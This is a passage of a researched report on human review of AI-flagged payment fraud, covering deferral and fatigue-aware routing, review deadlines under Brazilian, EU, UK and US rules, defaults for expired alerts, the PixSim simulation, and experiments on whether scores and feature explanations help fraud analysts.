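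Neither adjustment helps if the team is too small. Suppose the firm requires a person to review every case above a certain risk, however long the queue is. These cases arrive at 50 an hour when the model is reliable and 120 an hour when it isn't. If the model is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 64 an hour, and seven reviewers who can each handle ten an hour will keep up in the long run. If it is unreliable 30% of the time, the average is 71, and the queue will keep growing under any policy that respects the limit. The firm then has to hire more reviewers, improve the model or take on fewer customers.

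Even the first team would miss payment deadlines, because its queue would grow by 50 cases an hour while the model was unreliable. Most of those payments would pass their deadlines long before the average recovered. A fraud review team needs enough capacity for these periods, or a safe way to handle the cases it can't review in time.

Wang and Rachev also simulated a content-moderation team and reported that their policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. That comparison deserves little weight. Their fixed threshold sent fewer than 3% of cases to people, judging by its almost empty queue. On the costs and arrival rates they give, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 per minute, less than the 26 they report for the supposedly optimal policy. They also assume reviewers are perfect and never tire. The argument for a higher threshold in a busy queue doesn't depend on the simulation,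 but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Routing around tired reviewers

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, April 2026) drops the assumption that reviewers never tire. Its method, FALCON, is designed to decide whether to send a case to a person based on both the case itself and how many cases that person has already handled. It tracks this number with a counter that starts at zero, rises by one each time the person receives a case, and stays the same when the AI system decides.

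The person's accuracy depends on that counter. It rises at first, as they warm up, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum:

- before the peak: accuracy = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (n ÷ n₁)²
- after the peak: accuracy = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Here *n* is the number of cases handled, w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, n₁ is the number of cases at the peak, n₂ is the number at which the decline is halfway, and *k* sets the steepness of the decline. The system learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the person's expected workload between a lower and an upper limit. For example, to have the AI decide about 40% of cases, the designers set the person's limits at 55% and 65%. Because each assignment affects later accuracy, the system may give a moderately hard case to the AI now so that the person can take a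 harder one later.

The tests used four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. The people were again simulated. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over every possible split of work between person and machine. FALCON scored 74.0% on the everyday objects, compared with 71.0% for the best competing method. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. In a separate test on the everyday objects, its lead was larger when the simulated person tired quickly.

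These gains depend on people's accuracy following the assumed fatigue curve. In the main test on everyday objects, the simulated person's accuracy started at 70% to 90% and eventually fell towards 40% or 50%, reaching the midpoint of that decline after 50 to 100 images. The English mammogram experts showed no such decline. Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve from a 1997 report on mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still did best. But if a firm's analysts don't decline like that, FALCON could give cases to a weaker model unnecessarily. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so breaks would have no effect.

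The workload counter would be safer for a fraud team to adopt than the curve. The team could use the counter to enforce each person's workload limit, and adjust for fatigue only if its own seeded cases showed a decline.

### What happens when reviewers see only hard cases?

All these methods tend to take easy cases away from people, which can mislead the firm about how accurate its analysts are. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and Ben on 90% and 50%. If 80% of Ana's cases are hard but only 20% of Ben's are, Ana will be right 75% of the time and Ben 82%. Ben looks better, although Ana is better at both kinds. Alves and colleagues raise this problem in their paper on DeCCaF and suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases so that the firm can compare them fairly.

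Random cases would also help the routing system. Leitão and colleagues point out that if analysts have only seen cases where the model had low confidence, their records are a poor guide to how they would do on others. Those records might therefore never show that analysts are good at spotting a kind of fraud the model approves with high confidence. Random cases take time to review and most will be dull, but they also remind reviewers what ordinary payments look like.

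### How can a firm learn from cases nobody checked?

A firm rarely learns whether the payments it refused were good. This problem, known as selective labels, makes most inputs to the value-of-review calculation hard to measure. Disputes reveal fraud among approved payments, but they usually arrive weeks later. If the firm trains its next model only on the cases it investigated, it may keep missing the same kinds of fraud.

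Random audits are the most direct remedy. Deng proposes checking a random sample of all cases, including those the system would decide alone, and automating only where the results show that errors are rare enough. Audits add to reviewers' work, but they can also justify more automation. In a simulation on online payments, with results arriving after three days, people reviewed 27.0% of all cases when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23.2%, because the better evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves added so much work.

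Audit results also go out of date. Deng proves that no amount of past data can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. The firm in the same payments data wanted no more than 2% of automatically approved payments to be fraudulent. It could automate 84.4% of cases if it assumed the risk was stable, but only 5.4% if it allowed for the risk rising by 0.05 percentage points a day.

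These audits were simulated on datasets that already contained the answers. A real auditor may miss fraud too, as the analysts at the 2019 merchant did about half the time, so where it can, a firm should wait to see whether customers dispute the payments rather than rely on the auditor. To check whether its refusals are right, the firm may have to approve a few payments it would otherwise refuse. This is expensive if most of them are fraudulent, so the firm might test only small payments, although the results may not hold for large ones.

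A firm can also compare reviewers without knowing which refused payments were fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues describe comparing how much each person refuses and how much fraud they approve. If two analysts receive similar alerts and both refuse 20%, but 5% of one's approvals turn out to be fraudulent and 8% of the other's, the first is choosing better. This works only if the firm assigns alerts at random or can adjust for differences in the alerts each analyst receives.

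### Is it fair to let the backlog decide?

If the threshold depends on the backlog, two identical customers can get different treatment. The system may approve a £2,000 payment at six in the evening that a person would have checked at ten in the morning. Wang and Rachev accept this, writing that the best quality standards "are not absolute but relative to available capacity". A customer who loses money to a fraud that a less busy team would have stopped has a reasonable complaint.

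A fixed threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because in a long queue the second payment may get a rushed review, or none before its deadline. A firm that can't review every case must either leave the least risky ones out of review on purpose or miss whichever ones run out of time. It can also limit the inequality by always sending cases above a ceiling to a person, as in the capacity example.

The firm should be more careful about automating refusals than approvals. When the review team has a backlog, the firm can raise the lower edge of the review band so that the team checks fewer of the payments most likely to be good. If it also lowers the upper edge, some honest customers will have their payments refused, or lose their accounts, because the team was busy. Where a refusal has significant effects, removing the reviewer may also bring the decision under the UK or EU rules on automated decisions.

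If the threshold for human review rises with the backlog, criminals could trigger hundreds of small alerts and then send a large payment while the threshold is high. A ceiling based on expected loss would catch the large payment, and random checks below the ceiling would make it harder for criminals to know which payments are safe to send.

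## How long should a reviewer have, and what happens when time runs out?

Sending the right cases to reviewers helps only if they decide them in time. When a payment's deadline passes, it either goes through or doesn't, even if nobody has reviewed it.

### What should a firm time?

Suppose a system flags a payment at 10:00. A reviewer opens the alert at 10:18 and spends two minutes reading it and leaving the customer a message. The customer calls back at 10:27, they talk for two minutes, and the reviewer approves the payment at 10:29. The time to first look was 18 minutes, the time to decision was 29 minutes, and the handling time was four minutes.

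The time to first look depends mainly on staffing and on the order in which reviewers take cases. The time to decision is what matters to the customer and usually to the law. Only the handling time gives any sign of how much care the reviewer took. A manager who wants to shorten the 29 minutes should start with the 18 minutes in which nobody was working on the case, because shortening the other four would probably make the review worse.

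Averages make poor targets for any of these. Suppose two teams each receive 100 alerts, and each alert has a 30-minute deadline. The first team decides every alert in 12 minutes. The second decides 90 of them in five minutes each and the other ten in an hour each, for an average of 10.5 minutes. The second team has the lower average, although it missed ten deadlines and the first team missed none. The first team would meet a percentile target, such as "95% of alerts decided within 30 minutes", and the second would not.

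A percentile target treats an alert that is one minute late the same as one that is six hours late, and the 5% of alerts allowed to be late could include the largest payments. Once an alert has missed the target, finishing it can't improve the score, so a team under pressure will be tempted to leave it and start a new one. A firm should therefore also report how many alerts expired and how much money they involved.

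### How long does the law allow?

Fraud reviewers work to very different legal deadlines depending on the country and the type of payment.

| Rule | Longest time allowed | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, hold by the paying bank | 30 minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on business days, 60 minutes otherwise | The bank must have authorised or rejected the payment |
| Brazil, block by the receiving bank | 72 hours | The block ends |
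| EU instant transfers | 10 seconds | Without confirmation, the payer gets the money back |
| UK, delay of a suspicious payment | End of the fourth business day after the order | The bank must have made or refused the payment |
| US, disputed electronic transfers | 10 business days, or generally 45 days if the bank credits the customer in the meantime | The bank must have finished investigating |
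| US, suspicious activity reports | Usually 30 days from detection | The report is late, but no payment moves or stops |

The Brazilian limits apply to Pix, the country's instant-payment system. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix*, an ordinary Pix payment must settle within 40 seconds. If the paying bank suspects fraud, it can take up to 30 or 60 minutes after receiving the customer's order to authorise the payment. It must tell the customer about the suspicion and let them cancel while it investigates.

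It is less clear what the bank should do with a payment that is still undecided when the hold ends. *PixSim*, the simulator of Pix fraud described earlier, assumes that the payment settles, but a central bank director quoted by CriptoFácil said that a bank which still strongly suspected fraud would refuse it. Slides from Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) partly reconcile the two. A bank must reject a payment if it has a "founded" suspicion of fraud, while a lesser suspicion only allows it to use the timer. The slides also list the lack of an objective test for distinguishing the two kinds of suspicion as a problem to fix. An unopened alert would seldom amount to a founded suspicion unless its score was very high, so *PixSim*'s assumption is reasonable for most unopened alerts.

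The receiving bank has a separate and much longer period. It can block suspicious funds for up to 72 hours, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. The block helps only if the money is still in the account.

No person can review an EU instant transfer while it is under way. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) governs these transfers. Elvinger Hoss' *New Regulation on Instant Credit Transfers*, a law firm's summary, explains that the receiving bank has ten seconds to credit the money and confirm the credit. If the paying bank receives no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Software therefore has to make the decision, and people can only set its rules beforehand or investigate afterwards.

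The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation may add to that later work. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the agreed text requires providers to monitor instant transfers in real time and makes refunds depend partly on whether they did so. According to William Fry, the reform will also require the receiving provider to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. A freeze there could give a reviewer time that the ten-second limit doesn't allow at the sending end.

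In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally require a bank to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. The bank may take longer if, by then, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. It can use the extra time only to contact the payer or another relevant party, and must decide by the end of the fourth business day. For an order received on a Monday morning, the bank needs its grounds by the end of Tuesday and a decision by the end of Friday. If it doesn't establish those grounds until Wednesday, it can't use the extra days.

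A high fraud score may not be enough to establish grounds for suspicion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK payment firms, tells them in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) to take their technology's assessments into account. But it also wants the suspicion to have an "objective factual foundation", and warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious.

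In the consultation on the guidance, some firms asked what they should do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found nothing to support the suspicion. The FCA replied only that a delay does not change the terms on which a firm may refuse a payment. UK law therefore sets a deadline for the bank's decision without setting a default outcome if the bank can't decide.

Regulation E, the US rule on disputed transfers, applies after the money has left the account. If the bank can't finish its investigation in ten business days, it can generally take up to 45 days in total, as long as it credits the disputed amount to the customer in the meantime. This way, a slow investigation doesn't leave the customer without the money, and the bank has a financial reason to finish promptly.

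### Working back from the deadline

A firm can work out how soon a reviewer must open each alert by subtracting the time a slower review takes from the legal limit. If it uses the average review time instead, many reviews will finish late.

*PixSim* assumes that the median review takes six minutes, with a long tail of slower ones. Under its assumed distribution, 95% of reviews finish within about 16 minutes, so a reviewer must open an alert within 14 minutes to have a 95% chance of deciding within Brazil's 30-minute daytime limit. The chance falls to about 80% if ten minutes remain when the reviewer opens the alert, and to 50% if six minutes remain.

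Under a 30-minute limit, a target of opening every alert within 25 minutes would let many payments expire mid-review. If reviewers often need to phone the customer, the firm must also allow for unanswered calls and set an even earlier target.

### Who pays when nobody decides?

An expiry default is the rule for what happens to a case that nobody has decided by the deadline. The main options are to release the payment, refuse it, extend the hold or escalate the case to someone more senior. The choice affects who bears the consequences of a missed deadline.

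| Default | If the payment was fraudulent | If the payment was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The victim loses the money, or the bank does if it has to reimburse them | The customer has only had to wait |
| Refuse | The firm stops this payment, though the victim may try again elsewhere | The customer must pay another way, and a shop may lose the sale |
| Extend | The firm keeps a chance of stopping the payment | The customer waits longer and may face late-payment charges |
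| Escalate | A senior reviewer may stop the payment | The customer waits, and the senior reviewer has less time for other cases |

Whether it is cheaper to release or refuse an expired payment depends on how likely it is to be fraudulent. In the study of the 2019 merchant, a missed fraud was valued at three times the payment and a wrongful refusal at 0.8 times. If 100 equal payments from the merchant's review band expired and 15 were fraudulent, releasing them all would cost the merchant the value of 45 payments, and refusing them all would cost the value of 68. On those costs, release is cheaper when the chance of fraud is below about 21%, and refusal is cheaper above that. A firm can therefore use each alert's score and amount to set its default when the alert is created, instead of using one default for the whole queue.

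Refusing a payment also stops less fraud than it appears to. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts a fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first refuses. They wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of paying, and the final guidance confirms that the rules on payment times do not prevent this. If a bank refuses a payment because time ran out, it may not have that conversation with the customer.

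A firm can extend the deadline only where the law allows it. In the UK, a firm that uses the extra days must cover any interest and charges that the customer incurs directly because of the delay, even if it was right to refuse the payment. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment.

Escalation has to start well before the deadline, because escalating at the deadline would extend the hold. At the 2019 merchant, the researchers allowed ten minutes for an escalated case. Under a 30-minute limit, the case would have to reach the senior reviewer by minute 20, so the firm would need to pass it on earlier if senior reviewers were likely to be busy.

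Releasing a payment when the review deadline expires is the most convenient default and the easiest to overlook. The customer is happy, and the payment settles without anyone having decided to approve it. The firm's records may show only an alert followed by a completed payment, just as they would if a reviewer had checked and approved it. If the payment later turns out to be fraudulent, a manager looking at the file could blame a reviewer who never saw it.

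The confusion also affects the firm's statistics. A team that reviews 30 of 100 alerts, refuses six of them and lets the other 70 expire has refused 20% of what it reviewed. If the firm counts every completed payment as an approval, the refusal rate appears to be 6%, and it looks as if either the team is lenient or very few of the flagged payments were fraudulent. *PixSim* avoids this by recording whether a rule, an analyst or the expiry of the hold decided each payment, and a real firm could easily do the same.

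If the system refuses a case because the review deadline has passed, the refusal is automated, so the legal safeguards on automated decisions may apply even though the case was waiting for a person.

### What happens when a simulated team runs out of time?

*PixSim* is the most detailed attempt to measure what missed deadlines cost. It covers a system in which stolen money is very hard to recover. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery process returned only 9% of the money in the fraud claims that banks accepted. In one case from the central bank's training material, criminals took R$863,000 from five victims. The money left the first accounts within two to four minutes and moved through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

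The simulator creates about 1.08 million accounts and runs about 35.7 million payments through them every 30 days. It includes four kinds of fraud: scams, account takeovers, false requests to return a mistaken payment, and swapped QR codes. A model scores every payment, and a rule then approves it, refuses it or holds it for an analyst. If no analyst decides within 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, the held payment settles.

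The simulation's developers fitted four of its settings to the central bank's statistics for 2025. With those settings fixed, the full-scale simulation recovered 9.6% of the stolen money through the official process, close to the real 9.0%. It was less accurate under the new rules that applied from February to April 2026, recovering 11.4% against a real figure of 14.2%. The developers reported this as a failure and didn't adjust the model to hide it.

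The analysts are a weaker part of the model because their speed and accuracy are assumed. They take alerts in order of arrival. Besides the rates already given for account takeovers and scams, the developers assumed that analysts refuse 60% of QR-code frauds and 50% of false refund requests, and wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. They also assumed that queue length doesn't affect any of these rates.

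The standard team has six analysts, for a workload that would keep about five of them busy. When the team's hours were spread evenly over the day and night, 52% of one rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% when the same number of hours followed the pattern of arrivals. The share of victims' money lost for good fell from about 27% to 12%. Of the changes tested, matching shifts to arrivals would be the easiest for a firm to copy, because it needs no extra hours and no better model.

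The second result compares two rules for using the team. The fixed rule sends every payment above a certain score to an analyst and automatically refuses those above a higher score. The queue-aware rule raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows, for the reasons given in the previous section, and never refuses a payment automatically. The table shows averages over ten simulated worlds. With no fraud checks, victims lost about 78% of the money.

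| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13.1% | 1% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 19% | 18.1% | 1% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 59% | 29.0% | 3% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 77% | 34.1% | 12% | 31.9% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule is clearly better because it refuses the most suspicious payments without using anyone's time. With three, 77% of its alerts expire and its advantage disappears. Across a larger set of 20 worlds, the fixed rule led by 10 percentage points with six analysts, but with three the difference was too small to tell which rule was better. Halving the team made the fixed rule do worse relative to the other rule in all 20 worlds.

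With four analysts, the queue-aware rule appeared to win by 4.6 points. The developers had not predicted this, so they decided what would count as confirmation and then ran ten more worlds. The lead shrank to 1.7 points, with a margin of error from a 1.6-point deficit to a 5.1-point lead, which did not meet their test. The evidence supports the claim that understaffing removes the fixed rule's advantage, but not that the queue-aware rule is better overall at any team size.

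A bank acting alone might reach a different conclusion, because the figures for money lost assume that every bank in Brazil uses the same rule. Under that assumption, a payment missed at the first bank may be caught when the criminals try to move the money on. A single bank can count only on stopping its own customers' payments. By that measure, the queue-aware rule looks considerably better for an understaffed bank. With three analysts, it stopped 40.2% of the money, compared with 24.4% for the fixed rule. With six analysts, the fixed rule stopped more, 56.5% compared with 51.6%.

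The two rules respond differently to the queue, and only the fixed one refuses payments automatically. A rule that adjusted to the queue and also refused payments automatically might do better than either, but the published comparison does not include one.

The simulation also shows how an overloaded team can appear to improve. Over 20 days, the fixed rule with six analysts refused 404 honest payments. With three analysts, it refused 127, mainly because so few alerts reached a person. A manager who watched only customer complaints might think halving the team had worked.

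*PixSim* always releases payments when their alerts expire, but its figures can be used to estimate roughly whether refusing them would be cheaper. It puts the harm of a wrongful refusal at R$50 plus 2% of the payment. For a payment of R$1,975, the average size of an accepted fraud claim, that is about R$90, while a fraud that size would cost about R$1,550 after average recoveries. Refusal would then be cheaper whenever the chance of fraud was above 5.5%. About 6% of the fixed rule's alerts were payments by fraud victims, so refusing and releasing would cost about the same for the average alert, and refusing only the higher-scoring ones would probably save money. Whether Brazilian rules would allow this depends on the distinction between suspicion and founded suspicion, which is undefined.

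### Which alert should come first?

In *PixSim*, three analysts with enough work for five decided only 23% of the fixed rule's alerts in time, though they should have been able to finish about 60%. The order in which they worked through the alerts is a likely reason.

Suppose three reviewers each take six minutes per alert, so together they can decide 30 an hour. Fifty alerts arrive every hour, and each expires 30 minutes after it arrives. If the reviewers always open the oldest alert first, the wait grows steadily. Any alert that arrives after the first 36 minutes waits at least 24 minutes before someone opens it, so it expires before the review is finished, even though the reviewers are working constantly.

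Reviewers can fix most of this by skipping any alert with less than six minutes left, which lets them decide about 30 of every 50. Opening the newest alert first would let them decide about as many. But in both cases, arrival time determines which 20 go unreviewed. It would be better to rank alerts by the expected saving per minute of review, as in the previous section, and to leave out those that nobody can finish in time.

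When the team can keep up, it should open the alert with the earliest deadline first. If one reviewer has several alerts waiting and some order meets every deadline, this one does. When all alerts have the same time limit, this means taking the oldest first, but when time limits differ, a newer alert may come first. At 4 p.m., for example, a card order placed at 3 p.m. can wait if its parcel leaves at 6 p.m., but an instant transfer made at 3:45 may expire at 4:15.

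A mixed queue therefore needs deadlines that reflect how much harm a delay does and whether the firm can undo a mistake.

| Case | Can the firm undo a wrong decision? | Reasonable deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Large instant transfer to a new recipient | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Well inside the legal hold, with refusal as the default if the score is high |
| Card order for goods in the warehouse | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Before dispatch, with the parcel held if necessary |
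| Frozen personal account | Yes, but the customer has no access to the money meanwhile | Hours, with escalation if nobody has looked |
| Old transactions that may need a report | The money has usually gone already | Days, well before the legal limit |

These deadlines are suggestions, and a firm should adjust them to its own losses. Most price approvals would rank below all four, because they can usually wait for the next scheduled price change.

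With strict tiers, reviewers may never reach the less urgent cases if urgent alerts keep arriving. A report due in 30 days then becomes urgent only when too little time is left to investigate properly. A firm can prevent this by reserving some hours each day for less urgent cases, or by moving a case up a tier as its deadline approaches.

### Does hurry make reviewers follow the model?

A reviewer short of time has a reason to rely on the system's answer. A hurried reviewer who agrees with the system more often will still be right in most cases, and the mistakes may not show up for weeks.

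The earlier studies of busy baggage screeners and rushed graders don't show how often a hurried person accepts wrong advice. Giving reviewers more time may not help. Locking the approve button for 30 seconds could do as little good as forcing people to answer slowly did in the laboratory searches for rare targets.

A firm could test whether a short deadline makes its reviewers less accurate by adding cases in which the model's score is known to be wrong. It would give reviewers three minutes for some of these cases and ten for others, chosen at random, and compare how often they accept the wrong score. Comparing quick and slow decisions in the ordinary queue would be misleading, because reviewers spend longer on difficult cases.

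*PixSim* assumes that accuracy doesn't depend on the queue, and could therefore overstate how well overloaded teams perform. If real analysts approve more fraud when rushed, the loss from halving a team would be greater than in the simulation.

### How can a team meet its target without reading?

Suppose a team receives 100 alerts and has time to review 80 of them properly before the deadline. Expired alerts are released. If the team is honest, it lets the other 20 expire, so it decides 80% on time and misses a 95% target. If it instead approves those 20 without opening them just before the deadline, it reports that it decided 100% on time.

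The same payments, including the same frauds, go through in both cases. The second team has only changed the record from "expired" to "approved". Its managers will see no need for more staff, and may conclude that the team can handle more alerts. Reviewers may also learn that approving cases unread is a quick way to catch up, and start doing it when they still have time to read them.

A firm can reduce the temptation by letting reviewers mark an alert as "not reviewed, out of time" without penalty, and by holding managers responsible for how often that happens. It should also exclude cases that need a person from targets designed for software. Banco Central do Brasil, for example, requires paying banks to start half of Pix payments within 0.9 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds, but it doesn't count payments with an extended hold for suspected fraud.

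Reviewers can also fall into the habit of using all the time available. The FCA says a firm must make a delayed payment as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead, and may not simply wait until the fourth business day. It also expects firms to record the grounds for each suspicion, the length of the delay, the value of the payment, whether it eventually went through, and whether the firm had identified the customer as vulnerable. With those records, a firm can check whether reviewers make many of their decisions just before the deadline, and whether almost all of those payments go through.

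## Do scores and feature explanations help reviewers decide?

Most review screens explain in some way why the system flagged a case, to help reviewers decide faster and better. In the most realistic test with professional fraud analysts, showing the risk score made them faster, but explaining the score slowed them down again. Neither clearly reduced the money lost to mistakes. Some newer studies are more favourable, but few of them involved professional fraud reviewers.

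### One alert, four displays

Suppose a shop sends payments that score from 500 to 617 to a reviewer, as the 2019 merchant did. The average payment scores 300. A £240 order for headphones scores 560, mainly because the delivery address is new and the buyer's email account is two days old. The shop could show this order to a reviewer in four ways.

| Display | What is on the screen | What the reviewer can learn | What is missing |
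|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 560 out of 1,000 | The model rates this order as riskier than most | What raised the score |
| Reason code | "New delivery address" | Where to look first | How much the address mattered, and what else did |
| Feature attribution | New address +155, new email account +105, amount +40, card used here before −40 | Which inputs moved the score, and how far | How the inputs work together |
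| Counterfactual | "Would have passed if this card had used the address before" | One change that would have altered the result | Other changes that would have done the same |

A score of 560 doesn't mean a 56% chance of fraud. In the merchant's review band, only 15% of payments were fraudulent.

The figures in the attribution chart add up to the difference between this order's score and the average. SHAP, the best-known method, calculates each figure by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that input makes to the score. Suppose the new address alone would raise an average payment's score from 300 to 400, the new email account alone would raise it to 350, and both together would raise it to 560. The address adds 100 if it comes first and 210 if it comes after the email account, for an average of 155. The email account adds 50 if it comes first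 and 160 if it comes after the address, for an average of 105. The contributions of the other two inputs cancel out.

The chart doesn't show that this order looks risky because of the combination. A reviewer who discovers that the address is the customer's office might subtract 155 and expect a score of 405, but the model would give 350.

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. This order has at least two, because it would also have passed with an older email account. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) discusses how a single case can have many counterfactuals, so somebody has to decide which to show. Reviewers can also read too much into the one they see. If a payment would have passed at £120, most people would assume it would also have passed at £100. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect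 Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such natural assumptions can be false when the model is complex.

Counterfactuals arguably suit customers better than reviewers, because a customer may want to know what to change, while a reviewer wants to know whether the payment is fraudulent. The Court of Justice has suggested a similar kind of explanation for customers. The card-fraud system design in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) runs SHAP on every payment but produces counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews.

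None of the four displays contains evidence that the model lacked, such as the fact that the address is the customer's office.

### An experiment in which half the payments were fraudulent

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested these displays on three professional analysts at the 2019 merchant. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments using only the payment details, then 200 more with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments with each of three kinds of feature attribution. These were SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's scores for slightly altered copies of the case; and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

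| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 57% to 60% | 43 to 50 seconds |

The score seemed to make the analysts faster but much less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though that improvement was not statistically significant. Even the drop in accuracy from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, meaning a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues had set their significance threshold at 10%, but many researchers require 5%.

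The sample was also unrealistic because the researchers had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, which meant guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When the analysts could see the model's score, they still approved more than three-quarters of the payments, perhaps because they were used to a queue with much less fraud.

LIME's explanations varied little from case to case. They drew on only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of the explanations. Such similar lists can't help analysts much in telling one payment from another. The analysts were less likely to agree that LIME had helped them decide faster.

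### What changed with a realistic queue?

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments for each display and let the analysts escalate difficult cases. They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, a measure based on the costs of mistakes described earlier:

Percent dollar regret = (3 × F + 0.8 × W) ÷ (4 × G)

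*F* is the value of the frauds that analysts approved, *W* is the value of the good payments they refused, and *G* is the value of all the good payments. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose later purchases are worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The denominator is the revenue from perfect decisions, which includes each good payment and later purchases worth three times as much.

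If all payments were the same size, approving everything would give a regret of 13.2%, and refusing everything would give 20%. The table shows the analysts' results. The published mean times include ten minutes for each escalated case, so the third column subtracts those minutes to estimate how long the analysts themselves spent.

| What the analysts saw | Mean time | Analyst's own time | Fraud caught | Regret |
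|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79 seconds | 44 seconds | 49% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 38 seconds | 49% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67 seconds | 48 seconds | 38% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 49 seconds | 41% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 58 seconds | 42 seconds | 39% | 11.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 56 seconds | 49 seconds | 39% | 9.0% |
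| Score and irrelevant inputs | 62 seconds | 53 seconds | 30% | 9.7% |

TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. In the last two rows, the analysts saw fake explanations. One kind listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the number of cents in the price.

The score cut the mean time by 28 seconds, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. The analysts' own work took only about six seconds less. A firm whose analysts rarely escalate can therefore expect a much smaller reduction.

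The analysts' accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with the score, because they refused fewer good payments. Regret hardly changed, because they missed as much fraud as before.

Adding a genuine explanation didn't significantly improve any measure of the analysts' decisions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret under other assumptions, such as a missed fraud costing between one and six times the payment, and found no significant difference between any of the displays.

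The share of fraud caught fell from 49% with the score alone to about 40% with explanations. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the fall amounts to roughly seven or eight frauds and could be chance. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a real loss or a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that explanations are harmless.

The fake explanations led to decisions about as good as the genuine ones. The analysts were not fooled, and rated the information much worse than when they had no explanation. But they didn't escalate more cases, and their regret was similar. The analysts don't seem to have been able to use whatever information the genuine explanations contained to make better decisions.

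Analysts felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, though the difference was not significant. A firm that chooses a display by asking its analysts which one they like could easily end up with slower reviews and no better decisions.

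### Why did the two experiments disagree?

Part of the difference arises because accuracy depends on the share of payments that are fraudulent. An analyst who catches 49% of fraud and wrongly refuses 12% of good payments is right 82% of the time when 15% of payments are fraudulent, but 69% of the time when half are. Accuracy figures from the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

But this doesn't explain why the score reduced accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate didn't match what the analysts expected. The samples were small, so the difference could also be due to chance. The later experiment is the better guide to a real queue because it used the real fraud rate, but it also has serious limits.

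Only three analysts took part, all that the merchant had. They saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the time that the score appeared to save. Practice can't explain why they were slower with genuine explanations than with the score alone, because it should have made them faster. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the fake explanations were the last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then, which would make the fakes look better than they were.

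In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, while another said they had double-checked them. At least some of this checking was more thorough than it would have been on live payments, so explanations may slow analysts down less in practice than they did in the experiment. The analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes, unlike in their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

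All the payments came from the review band, where the model's predictions were uncertain. An explanation might be more useful when a confident prediction is wrong, for example because a customer's address is out of date, but neither experiment tested that.

To improve the screen, the analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the other data and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One wanted all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling.

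### Do newer studies find a benefit?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw AI advice with an explanation were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than those who saw only the advice, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The difference was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest.

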